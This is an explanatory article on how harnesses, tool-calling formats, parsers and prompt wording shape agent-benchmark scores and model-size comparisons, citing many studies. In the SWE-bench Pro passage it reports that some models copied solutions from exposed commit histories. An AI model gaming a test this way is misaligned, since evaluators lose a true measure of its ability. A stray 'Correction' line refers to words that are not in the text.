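# Comparing models of different sizes on agent benchmarks: tool-calling interfaces, prompts and reporting standards

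## How an agent benchmark turns a model into a score

An agent benchmark is a test in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer system and a program checks whether it succeeded. A task may be to repair a bug in a code repository, find a fact that takes several web searches, or rebook a customer's flight. Older benchmarks graded a model's written answer to a question, while an agent benchmark usually grades the state in which the model leaves the repository or database, often after dozens of steps. Developers, buyers and researchers use the resulting percentages to decide which model is better, and whether a small, cheap model can do the work of a large one.

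A language model by itself cannot take any of those steps. It reads tokens (the fragments of words into which software cuts text) and produces more tokens. The software around the model, called the harness, does the rest. It builds the model's prompts, offers it tools, runs its calls, manages its context (the text the model can read at each step) and stops the run. Many papers call this software a scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "scaffold" for the prompts, tools and control logic around the model, and "harness" for the system that schedules runs across hundreds of virtual machines.

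### One task, turn by turn

Suppose a repository contains a function that returns the number of days in a month, and a test that fails because the function returns 28 for February 2024. The task is to make the test pass. The evaluator (whoever runs the benchmark) puts the repository in a container, an isolated file system where a stray command cannot damage anything outside it, and starts the harness.

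The harness first assembles its messages. The system prompt gives standing instructions, such as to work only inside the repository and to call a submit tool at the end. Another message comes from a prompt template, a fixed instruction text into which the harness inserts the bug report. The harness also includes tool descriptions, which give each tool a name, a line on its use and a schema of its arguments. Suppose there are three tools, one to run a shell command, one to replace lines in a file and one to submit the work. By this point the evaluator has already made many choices, including the wording, the number of tools, and whether the model gets a file editor or only the shell.

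A model takes a sequence of tokens as input, and a chat template is the rule that turns messages and tool descriptions into that exact sequence. The sequence begins with a marker that opens the system's turn, followed by the system text, the tool list and a closing marker. The user's turn follows in the same format, and then a final marker opens the model's turn. Developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) normally ship a template with the weights, and the server that hosts the model applies it, so whoever picks the server also picks the template. The research group Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates among the reasons the same open model can score differently across providers.

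The model then generates a response. The evaluator has set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and usually a length cap and a level of reasoning effort. These settings aren't standardized even for simple tests. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 across four popular code libraries that run the same set of 198 multiple-choice questions. In the example, the model writes a sentence of reasoning and then a call to the shell tool with the command that runs the failing test.

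How it writes that call depends on the tool-calling interface, the agreed form in which the harness describes tools and the model must answer. There are two main kinds:

- In native function calling, the model writes the call in a structured format that its developer trained it to use, and the call travels through a dedicated field of the API or chat template. The harness receives a tool name and arguments as data.
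- In prompted calling, the harness describes the tools in ordinary prompt text and asks for a reply in some layout, perhaps a JSON object. The call comes back as text.

With prompted calling, the harness needs a parser, which is code that finds the call in the model's text and turns it into something a computer can run. Native calls also need parsing, but the server usually does it. If the model forgets a closing bracket, the parser can reject the reply, repair it, or send back an error message and let the model try again. How to handle such errors is also a choice, and with a strict parser the model wastes a turn on a punctuation mistake.

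A single results table can mix native tool calling with calls parsed from text. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) used native tool calling where possible and parsed text for the open-weight models. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scored eleven of its twelve models with native function calling, but Llama 3 had no native support and wrote its calls as text. Llama 3 came last, with an average of 14.6%, and the table doesn't show how much of that low score was due to the format.

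At this point the model has only proposed a call. Before anything runs, the harness may check the call against a list of permitted commands, ask for confirmation or reject it. In this example, the harness passes the command to the container, where the test runner prints forty lines of error trace. The evaluator decides in advance how long a command may take and whether the container can reach the internet.

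The harness can then return all forty lines of the result, only the last ten, or a summary. It appends this text to the conversation, the chat template renders the whole conversation again, and the second turn begins. In this toy case, the model opens the file, finds that the function ignores leap years, edits two lines, reruns the test and submits. On a real task, the history can outgrow the context window, and the harness then has to drop or compress old material.

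A run stops when the model submits or when it hits a limit. Deng and colleagues allowed 50 turns, and Yao and colleagues 30 actions. For a coding task, a separate program then runs tests that the model never saw and records a 1 or a 0. Scoring still requires some judgment. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Epoch's own runs use 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Evaluators must also decide how to score a run that ended because the API returned an error. In a trial of providers, Epoch counted such runs as failures after three retries, but for its public results it normally resolves the errors first.

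Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, put one step of this loop into three lines:

```
o_t = Observe(x_t, μ_t)
c_t = Context(g, o_1 … o_t, μ_t)
y_t ~ M( · | c_t)
```

At step *t* the environment emits a raw signal *x*, such as the test runner's output. The harness converts it into an observation *o*, using its own memory *μ*, and builds the context *c* from the task goal *g* and the observations to date. The model *M* then samples a proposal *y* based on that context, which is the only one of these steps that involves the model. The harness has four other functions, which are to control the loop, execute actions, update memory, and enforce budgets and permissions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of harness design, divides the harness into much the same six parts under other names.

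The loop dates from *ReAct* (2022), in which Shunyu Yao and co-authors had a model write a thought, take an action and read the result before its next thought. In 2024 the paper on SWE-agent, a harness for coding tasks, argued that the interface itself matters. Guo and colleagues describe that work as the first empirical demonstration that redesigning the interface could raise scores substantially with the same model. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), from a group at Princeton, argued that ranking agents by accuracy alone favours those that make a great many model calls for small gains. In 2025 members of that group built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. They found that earlier work had run four or more of those models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

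### What the score is a function of

That last finding is a problem because of what a score depends on. For a benchmark of *N* tasks, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a run succeeds on task *i*. The score is the average,

B(M, H, E) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N,

and a published percentage is an estimate of it from one run per task or a few. *M* is the model as some server runs it. *H* is the harness, with its prompts, parser and limits. *E* is the environment: the tasks, the container, any simulated user and the scoring program. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the score as B(M, H). The third term deserves its own letter because, as *When Agents Fail* points out, the environment and the criteria for success lie outside the harness, and either can change while the harness stays put.

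Suppose a leaderboard lists two models, and the first stands four points higher. If the first ran in harness H₁ and the second in H₂, the gap splits like this (with E fixed):

B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models inside H₁. The second is the difference the harness makes to M₂. The leaderboard gives only the total, because nobody ran M₂ in H₁. Splitting the gap through B(M₁, H₂) is equally valid, but it gives a different figure for the models whenever a harness suits one of them better than the other. A row that names only M therefore leaves the comparison undefined, because the difference between the models depends on the harness. The second bracket is often far from zero, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues find that changing the harness routinely shifts scores by more than the two to four points that papers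 present as progress.

A harness can completely hide the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which the harness makes every decision that affects the outcome, the model only fills slots in a template, and the scorer checks only the form of the submission. Any two models that can fill the slots then get the same score, however much leaderboard data is collected. At the opposite extreme, the harness leaves every such decision to the model and the scorer measures the right thing, so a difference in score reflects a difference in what the models did. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. The paper derives a practical test from this, which is that a benchmark's harness must leave to the model the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure.

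A score for a model and harness together is still useful to a company that will deploy that model in that harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguish three uses of an agent score: as a fact about a model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about a complete agent. They argue that only the last is well defined given how scores are currently reported, but readers mostly want to learn about the model. Each entry on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, comes from a model and a harness together, yet *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) had to reconstruct the pairs from metadata because the leaderboard doesn't explicitly identify either one.

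### The benchmarks

**SWE-bench Verified** contains 500 tasks from resolved GitHub issues in twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass hidden tests for the bug and tests that check that existing behaviour still works. OpenAI released this human-checked set in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks its reviewers audited, and signs that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions.

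**SWE-bench Pro** is the harder successor from Scale AI, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The exposed histories are a fault in *E*, and they inflate scores in any harness that lets a model read them. Much of the evidence on harness effects nevertheless comes from these two benchmarks.

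**Terminal-Bench 2** has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system, each with its own container and tests. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference harness that comes with the benchmark, Terminus 2. The harness uses prompted calling and offers a single tool, a live terminal session. With Terminus 2, the model replies with a JSON object containing its analysis, its plan, the keystrokes to send and a completion flag.

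**GAIA** (2023) consists of questions that require web search and several steps of reasoning. The answers are short, so a program can compare them with a reference answer.

**τ-bench** (tau-bench) tests customer service, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy while it reads and changes a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required.

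**The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)** measures a model's narrower skill of writing the right call when given a set of functions to choose from. In the original 2024 version, the user gave all the necessary information in one opening request, and later versions added longer exchanges.

### What "model size" can mean

Size most often means parameter count, the number of learned weights. A dense model uses all its weights on every token, so one figure is enough. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has two sizes. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count, the number of weights used per token, determines roughly how much computation each token takes.

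Which of two models is larger can depend on whether you count total or active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, while its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, is dense, so all 27 billion of its parameters are active.

(Correction: the opening words of that last sentence, up to "aside,", are a drafting slip and should be deleted. It should begin "Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has".)

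The newer model has about one-fifteenth as many total parameters as the older one, but more than 1.5 times as many active parameters. Alibaba Cloud reports that the newer model scores higher on both SWE-bench Verified (77.2 against 76.2) and Terminal-Bench 2 (59.3 against 52.5). This is a case of a smaller model beating a larger one only if size is measured by total parameters.

The developers of many commercial models don't publish a parameter count, but they do publish a price and a product tier, such as Haiku, mini or Flash. Kapoor and colleagues describe their nine models by price per million input tokens, from $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. Price is a loose proxy for size, since it also reflects hardware, competition and the seller's margin.

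Within one family and generation, more parameters usually help, though sometimes by little. Guo and colleagues cite Llama 3.1, where the step from 70 to 405 billion parameters took more than four times the training compute and added 2.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Across families the order breaks down, as the Terminal-Bench 2 scores that Pi and colleagues list make plain:

| Model | Total parameters | Score (%) |
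|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-14B | 14 billion | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 billion | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 32 billion | 27.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 23.9 |

Pi and colleagues made the second 32-billion-parameter model by training the first further on terminal tasks. The two share an architecture, and the further training alone accounts for the 24-point difference between them. Parameter count does not show what a developer trained a model on, for how long, or how recently. The further-trained model's lead over the 480-billion-parameter model is less certain because the reported ranges overlap (27.4 ± 2.4 and 23.9 ± 2.8). Pi and colleagues also built part of their training data with the Terminus 2 prompt and then tested in Terminus 2. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with that harness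 rather than skill at the terminal, and scores from Terminus 2 alone cannot separate the two.

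## Tool-calling formats: native function calls, prompted calls and code

Familiarity with a reply format may have helped the Nemotron-Terminal models. Its effect is easier to study in isolation, by giving one model the same tools in two formats and comparing the scores. Several groups have done this since 2024, with mixed results.

### The same call in three notations

Take the first step of the leap-year task, in which the model runs the failing test. Suppose the tool's name is `run_shell`, and its schema asks for a command (a string) and a timeout (a whole number of seconds). Written as a native call, the step looks like this:

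```
{"name": "run_shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests/test_dates.py", "timeout": 60}}
```

One common layout for prompted calling is:

```
I will run the failing test first.
Action: run_shell
Action Input: {"command": "pytest tests/test_dates.py", "timeout": 60}
```

The model can also write a program. The harness then offers its tools as Python functions and runs whatever script comes back:

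```
from tools import run_shell
out = run_shell(command="pytest tests/test_dates.py", timeout=60)
print(out[-2000:])
```

In every version the model has to pick the right tool and fill in both arguments. The native call uses a notation that the developer has already trained the model on. With the prompted call, the model must follow a layout that may never have appeared in its training data, and it must stop writing after the call so that the harness can supply the result. The script has to be valid Python and print any output the model needs, but one script can loop over fifty files, which would take fifty separate calls in either of the other notations.

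Some errors in a call are less obvious than a missing bracket. If the model puts the 60 in quotation marks, the JSON still parses but the type is wrong. Some harnesses reject that call, while others convert the string to a number without reporting an error. If the model wraps a prompted call in a Markdown code fence, a parser that expects the call on the last line will miss it, though one that searches for "Action Input" will still find it.

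How the harness handles a formatting error can matter more than the error itself. Many loops treat a reply without a tool call as a sign that the model has finished. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudocode for such a loop, which returns as soon as a reply contains no tool call. If the parser misses a call at the first step, the run ends there and is scored as if the model had given up.

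### Missing, malformed and wrong calls

It helps to sort failed calls into three kinds:

- **Missing call.** The model answers in prose or stops when it should have used a tool.
- **Malformed call.** The model tries to use a tool, but the parser cannot read the call or the schema rejects it.
- **Wrong call.** The call runs, but it goes to the wrong tool or carries the wrong values, such as the path of a different test file.

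Only a wrong call is clear evidence about skill with tools, because the model used the correct format but chose the wrong action. A malformed call can come from a model that selected the right tool. A missing call is ambiguous because the model may have chosen not to use a tool, or may have requested one in a format the parser didn't recognize.

Wrong calls are common enough to count separately. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step calls with long contexts, finds that wrong parameter values cause a large share of errors in all four models it analyses, including 78.8% of those made by Qwen2.5-72B. All four models also tended to stop calling functions before they had the information they needed. They could clearly write function calls, so a missing call is sometimes a real failure of skill.

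Output that the parser cannot read can also raise a score on BFCL, which includes questions that none of the offered functions can answer, where the right response is to make no call. In the BFCL results of *ToLeaP* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.00 in every category that requires a call and 100.00 in the two that reward making none. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model of the same size, scores between 73 and 93 on the basic call categories, so the zeros seem more likely to reflect unreadable output than a complete inability to choose a function.

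Format failures sometimes keep models out of a results table. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests travel planning for several people at once, left MiniMax-M2.5 out of its main results for malformed JSON and Kimi-K2.5 for wrong tool names and invalid parameters. It also dropped Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 because they mostly failed to produce the required format.

### From first place to last

Lei and colleagues found one of the largest format effects. Their benchmark has 250 tasks and uses real tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for tool servers. In Standard mode, models get more than 220 tools, whose descriptions take up about 44,000 tokens. In Oracle mode, models get only the tools from the few servers that the task needs. Some APIs limit the number of tools (GPT-5's accepted at most 128), so the team also wrote a prompted version that puts all the descriptions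 in the system prompt. They compared native and prompted calls in both modes for six models, and in Oracle mode only for others, including GPT-5.

| Model | Oracle, native | Oracle, prompted | Standard, native | Standard, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 62.28 | 35.55 | 62.36 | 15.10 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.82 | 49.66 | 53.18 | 37.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.64 | 55.05 | 52.13 | 41.43 |
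| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.12 | 45.49 | 37.74 | 26.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.80 | 45.79 | 32.23 | 24.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.65 | 28.86 | 18.88 | 20.67 |
| GPT-5 | 68.06 | 68.28 | – | – |

In Standard mode, Claude-4-Sonnet drops from first of the six to last. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), gains 1.8 points, a difference of four or five tasks that may be chance. Claude's 43-point lead over Qwen in the native runs becomes a 6-point deficit in the prompted ones.

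Lei and colleagues blame a mismatch between the call format in their prompt and the one Claude learned in training. They report a hallucination rate above 70%, with Claude often writing a call and then making up the tool's response, although the prompt told it not to. The explanation is plausible, but they tried only one prompted layout, which left no room for visible reasoning because it allowed no text before or after the list of calls. Cutting off the reply after the list might have recovered much of the lost performance.

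In Oracle mode, the format changed none of the other models' scores by as much as 5 points. In Standard mode, four of the five remaining models lost between 7 and 15 points with prompted calls. The native runs had the same tool list, so its length alone cannot explain the loss. Prompted calling seems to lower scores more as the list grows.

Lei and colleagues report native and prompted scores together in their main results and mark the prompted ones with an asterisk. GPT-5 ranks first in Oracle mode with 68.1 but tenth of twelve in Standard mode with 23.4, far below Claude's 62.4. GPT-5's Standard score is prompted, however, because its API could not take the full list of tools. In the only format that both models ran in Standard mode, GPT-5 scores 8 points higher than Claude.

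### Where prompted calling wins

In 2024, *τ-bench* found that native calling consistently beat text formats for the best models of the time. Some later studies found the opposite, but they made quite different comparisons.

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had the model list every available tool with a YES or NO beside it. Average accuracy over ten models rose from 69.1% with native calls to 87.5%. The 6,400 trials used only 32 user messages, half of them to a customer service agent and half to a mental health agent. The tools took no arguments, so no model ever had to write a value. The new prompt also asked the model to think first and forced a decision on every tool, which makes it hard to leave a call out. The native runs had neither feature, so the study doesn't show how much of the 18-point gain came from dropping JSON.

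The gain also varied widely between models. GPT-5 went from 0.86 to 0.92, while Kimi K2 went from 0.40 to 0.90. Kimi K2 scored 32 points below GPT-5 Nano, a budget model, with native calls and 8 points above it with the YES/NO list. Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models invest less in training for structured calls. The researchers also accessed those models through a third-party host and the closed models through their developers, so a faulty parser at the host could have caused part of the difference.

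*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) tests small models on BFCL v3. The team ran five of them, Phi-4 Mini and four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in three ways: with native calls, with a plain prompt, and with its own prompt. Its own prompt usually scored highest. It raised Qwen3-4B's average on BFCL's curated questions from 88.6% with native calls to 94.1%.

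Nearly all of that gain comes from one category, questions that need a single simple call, where Qwen3-4B went from 75.3% to 96.0%. The other three categories moved by a point or less. After looking for recurring errors on BFCL itself, the team added an instruction to write argument values in the same format as the examples in the function's definition. The instruction is about values, so an evaluator could also give it to a model that makes native calls. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-4B averaged 88.7%, practically the same as with native calls.

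The other Qwen3 models show the same pattern, with plain-prompt and native averages that differ by less than 3 points, with one apparent exception. Qwen3-1.7B averages 65.3% with the plain prompt and 83.0% with native calls, but the plain-prompt average seems to include a missing category counted as zero. Over the three categories that have both scores, the model averages 87.3% with the plain prompt and 87.2% with native calls.

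Phi-4 Mini's results favor prompting. On the curated questions, it averaged 9.5% with native calls and 41.9% with the plain prompt. It scored 0.0% natively in three of the four categories, including one where it reached 69.0% when prompted. The prompted score shows that the model can often choose the right function, so the zero in that category most likely reflects the native format or its parser.

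Taheri and colleagues also compare their small models with commercial ones. On the simple calls, Qwen3-4B scored 96.0%, 23 points higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 72.6%. But Claude used native calls, without the advice about argument values. When both models used native calls, Qwen3-4B led by less than 3 points.

Prompted tool calls do not help every small model. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B used up its call budget on 61% of table tasks with the text interface, but on only 8% with the native one.

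Prompted calling clearly outperforms native calling when a model's native support is weak, when its parser fails, or when the prompt includes help that the native run lacks. On BFCL, the two formats score about the same for the Qwen3 models, which have working native support and got no extra help from the plain prompt.

### Calls written as code

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 questions from BFCL v4, comparing Python code with native JSON calls. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models, but the average score was lower with code (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%) because the other three models each lost between 20 and 27 points.

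Those three were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. They all separated the lines of a script with a backslash and the letter n where Python needs a real line break, so every script longer than one line crashed, and the scorer counted no correct calls. The test's design probably invites this mistake. The model delivers its script as an argument inside a native call to a shell tool, and a line break within a JSON string is written as a backslash and an n. The model therefore has to use one notation for line breaks in the JSON and another in the Python script it contains.

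Patel and colleagues rule out the prompt as the cause because GPT-5-nano wrote correct scripts with the same prompt. That evidence is not enough, since the same instructions can work for one model and fail for another. A harness that repaired the line breaks before running the script might also have saved most of those points. The comparison between model tiers depends on this failure. GPT-5.4 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini tie at 79.3% with JSON calls, but GPT-5.4 leads by 27 points with code. A small tier does not predict the failure, however, because GPT-5-nano, a small model from an earlier generation, handles line breaks correctly.

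The evidence for code among the 11 other models is weaker than the count suggests. Eight of them changed by less than the margin of error on their own scores (4 to 5 points), including one that did not change at all. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 (6.5 points) and GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra (10.6 points each) clearly improved.

Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs very many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every native call in tests that required up to 70, began to miss some at 72 and failed every test that required 100. When it used code, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 natively, so the limit is not inherent to native calling.

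The functions in this test only return their own arguments, so the test mainly measures how well a model writes calls, not how well it uses results. When one call depended on the result of another, the model worked out the intermediate value inside its script. In a real repository, a model often cannot do this, because it has to read the output of a failing test before it can choose what to edit.

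### Counting the calls that fail

Few benchmarks report format errors separately from scores. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) do in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, which presents a benchmark of 1,100 travel requests and ten tools. They served the open models with vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and saw no parsing failures from the Qwen models. When they replaced vLLM's tool calling with Qwen-Agent, a framework often used with Qwen models, the scores of the two models they tested changed by at most 1.3 points. For those models, at least, the score reflects planning and tool choice more than the tool-calling format.

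Cheng and colleagues class Gemma 3 and Llama 3.x as lacking native support for tool calls. These models often produced calls with broken structure or extra Markdown, which never ran. The team concludes that such models' scores reflect both the ability to solve the task and the ability to follow the call format. Among the calls that parsed, 33% to 49% of those from the Llama models broke the schema, for example by giving a place name where the tool required coordinates, compared with 3.0% to 7.4% for the Ministral 3 models. Llama-3.3-70B's overall score of 40.37 is therefore a poor measure of how well it can plan a trip.

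Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, tested 16 mostly small models on BFCL and other benchmarks. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they list Llama 3.1 and 3.2 as models with native support. Both groups used vLLM, so they mostly disagree about what "native" means. vLLM has a parser for Llama's call format, but that doesn't guarantee that the model writes the format reliably. Reporting how many calls parse would be more informative than listing a model as having native support.

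The travel benchmark also shows how failing to call tools can raise a model's overall score. That score is the average of three parts, one of which consists of requests that the tools cannot fulfil, where the model should say so at once without making a call. Llama-3.2-3B scores 4.39 and 5.79 on the two solvable parts and 90.33 on the unsolvable one. Its average of 33.50, nine-tenths of which comes from the unsolvable part, puts it just above Gemma 3 27B, a model nine times its size.

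Cheng and colleagues penalise errors by multiplying each task's score by the share of its calls that were valid. In the multi-turn part, this lowers MiniMax-M2's score from 78.44 to 66.79 and moves it from second to fourth place among the frontier models. Because the harness lets a model retry after an error, the penalty also counts mistakes that the model later fixed. Readers who object to this can use the raw score, which the paper reports alongside the error rate and the penalised score.

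In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a simpler check that other benchmarks could copy, the share of tool calls that the schema rejected. It was 3.3% across 14 models in a harness with no model-specific code or prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 1.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 2.1%. The team uses these figures to argue that its tool schema is not fitted to Claude's habits. A harness that validates arguments can log this rate with almost no extra work.

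A low rejection rate is reassuring, but it can hide failures. Ye and colleagues report only the six lowest rates. If 3.3% is a plain average over models, the other eight average about 4.7%, and any one of them could be much higher. A rejection rate also leaves out calls that the model never made or that the parser never recognised. To catch those, a harness would have to log, for each model, replies without a recognised call and replies that failed to parse.

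### BFCL's two modes, and taking the better one

BFCL labels each leaderboard entry as either FC (for "function calling") or Prompt. FC mode uses native calls, and Prompt mode uses prompted calls, which BFCL's own code parses. A model that supports both modes can appear twice.

When a model has an entry for each mode, the labels let readers estimate directly how much the format affects its score. But the ranking still mixes the two modes, so the gap between one model's native entry and another's prompted entry includes a format effect of unknown size. It is safer to compare models using rows with the same label, but even then, as Phi-4 Mini's zeros show, a native score can reflect a broken format.

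Sassella and colleagues go further and report only the better of the two modes. A good argument for this is that anyone who deploys a model will use whichever format works. The rule would also have replaced Claude's 15.10 and Phi-4 Mini's 9.5 with higher scores. The first of its two drawbacks is a small upward bias. Suppose a model is equally good in both modes and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The higher of the two scores will then exceed the true value by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. For 309 questions and a true score of 80%, σ is 2.3 points and the bias is about 1.3 points. In practice it will be smaller, since both modes use the same questions.

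The second drawback is that not every model gets two attempts. In the study by Sassella and colleagues, ten of the 16 models had a native mode and six could only run prompted. For the two Gemma models, the server's parser could not read the native output, so a second attempt did not help them. Printing both scores for every model that has them would keep the benefit of the rule and show readers which models had a choice.

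### What "the same interface" can mean

In a paper, "the same interface" may mean that every model gets the same tool descriptions and layout instructions, character for character, and that one parser applies the same rules to every reply, as in Terminus 2. Anyone can then read the prompt and rerun it, and an API's limit on the number of tools no longer matters. But the text will be closer to some models' training data than to others', and Claude's result in the prompted runs of Lei and colleagues suggests how much that mismatch can hurt performance. The full input also differs between models, because each chat template wraps the text in its own markers.

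The phrase can also mean that each model gets identical tools, with the same names, descriptions and schemas, but calls them in the native format its developer chose. This gives the evaluator less control, because a closed API does not reveal the exact text the model reads, and the quality of the server's parser affects the score. Models without a trained format are either left out or prompted instead, and prompting them produces tables that mix native and prompted calls.

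To compare models' skill with tools, giving each model the same tools in its native format is the better default wherever native support works, because malformed calls are then rare and most of the remaining errors are wrong calls. Giving every model identical text measures something narrower, how well a model handles a format designed by someone else. That is the right test for a company whose own software uses a call format that no developer has trained on.

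## Prompt wording and its effect on which model wins

After choosing the tools and the call format, an evaluator still has to word the instructions. For example, "Answer with the letter of the correct option only" and "Reply with a single letter" mean the same thing. The choice between them wouldn't affect a ranking if it raised or lowered every model's score equally.

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and co-authors found accuracy differences of up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats, and Moran Mizrahi and co-authors found that rewording an instruction changed how models ranked. Those experiments used much older models.

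In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tools increased the effect of wording for many pairs of models. Mateusz Modrzejewski and Tomasz Radzikowski had expected tools to reduce it, because a program returns the same result however the evaluator phrases the question. Before running the experiments, they wrote down a prediction that tools would halve the effect for every pair.

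### Measuring how far a comparison moves

A ranking depends on the difference between two models, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure how much that difference changes with the wording. For models *a* and *b*, a wording *w* and accuracy acc:

```
D_ab(w) = acc_a(w) − acc_b(w)
S_ab    = max D_ab(w) − min D_ab(w)      (over all wordings w)
```

The pairwise wording spread, *S*, measures how much the gap between two models' scores changes with the prompt wording. If a bad wording lowers both models' scores by 30 points, the spread is zero. A large spread doesn't always change which model wins. If one model leads by 30 points under one wording and by 10 under another, the spread is 0.20, but the same model wins both times.

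The second formula concerns tool use. Let *c* be the share of runs in which a model makes at least one tool call, *a1* its accuracy in those runs, and *a0* its accuracy in the rest. Then, for each wording,

acc(w) = a0 + c (a1 − a0).

This is a weighted average, so it is true by definition. It doesn't show that tool calls caused the higher accuracy, since a model may call tools more often on easier questions.

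Suppose a tool returns the answer, so that two models are always right when they call it (a1 = 1.00) and right half the time otherwise (a0 = 0.50). Model A calls the tool in 80% of runs under any wording, so it always scores 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.90. Model B calls it in 96% of runs under the first wording and scores 0.98, but calls it in only 50% under the second and scores 0.75. B wins by 8 points under the first wording and loses by 15 under the second, so the spread is 0.23. If the evaluator printed the tool's answer in the prompt, both models would score 1.00 and the spread would be zero.

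### Five wordings, with and without tools

The experiment covered six open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They answered questions about molecules, graphs (networks of nodes and links), musical scores, financial tables and mathematics. Each domain had five wordings of the instruction, none of which mentioned tools. The models always picked the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness between runs.

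Giving a model tools changes several things at once, so the researchers ran the same questions in several setups:

- **Direct answer.** The model fills in an answer line immediately.
- **Reasoning.** The model writes freely before the answer line.
- **Tool loop.** The model reads a description of the tools and can make up to six prompted calls.
- **Empty tools.** The loop is the same, but every tool replies "no information".
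- **Supplied report.** The tool's output is already in the prompt, and the model has nothing to call.

The main contrast is between the tool loop and reasoning without tools. Each comparison in the table is one pair of models given the input in one notation. Molecules, for example, have four notations, so 15 pairs make 60 comparisons.

| Domain | Comparisons | Wider spread with tools | Narrower | Median change in spread |
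|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 60 | 37 | 2 | +0.12 |
| Graphs | 45 | 12 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Music | 45 | 17 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Tables | 45 | 15 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics | 15 | 5 | 0 | +0.04 |

For molecules, the median spread was 0.17 with the tool loop and 0.02 with the supplied report. Accuracy was higher with tools (0.75–1.00) than with reasoning (0.46–0.57). An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have seen a clear improvement and missed that the ranking was less stable.

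A pair of models counts as reversed if one leads by more than 5 points under one prompt wording and trails by more than 5 under another. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs reversed in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. Without tools, no pair reversed in any domain, whether the models answered directly or reasoned first.

These reversals matter little to someone choosing a model. Picking the best model under one wording and then using it under the other four lost an average of 3 points of accuracy in music and less than 1 point elsewhere. The reversals are a bigger problem for leaderboards, which report the ranking itself.

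### The wording changes whether the model calls

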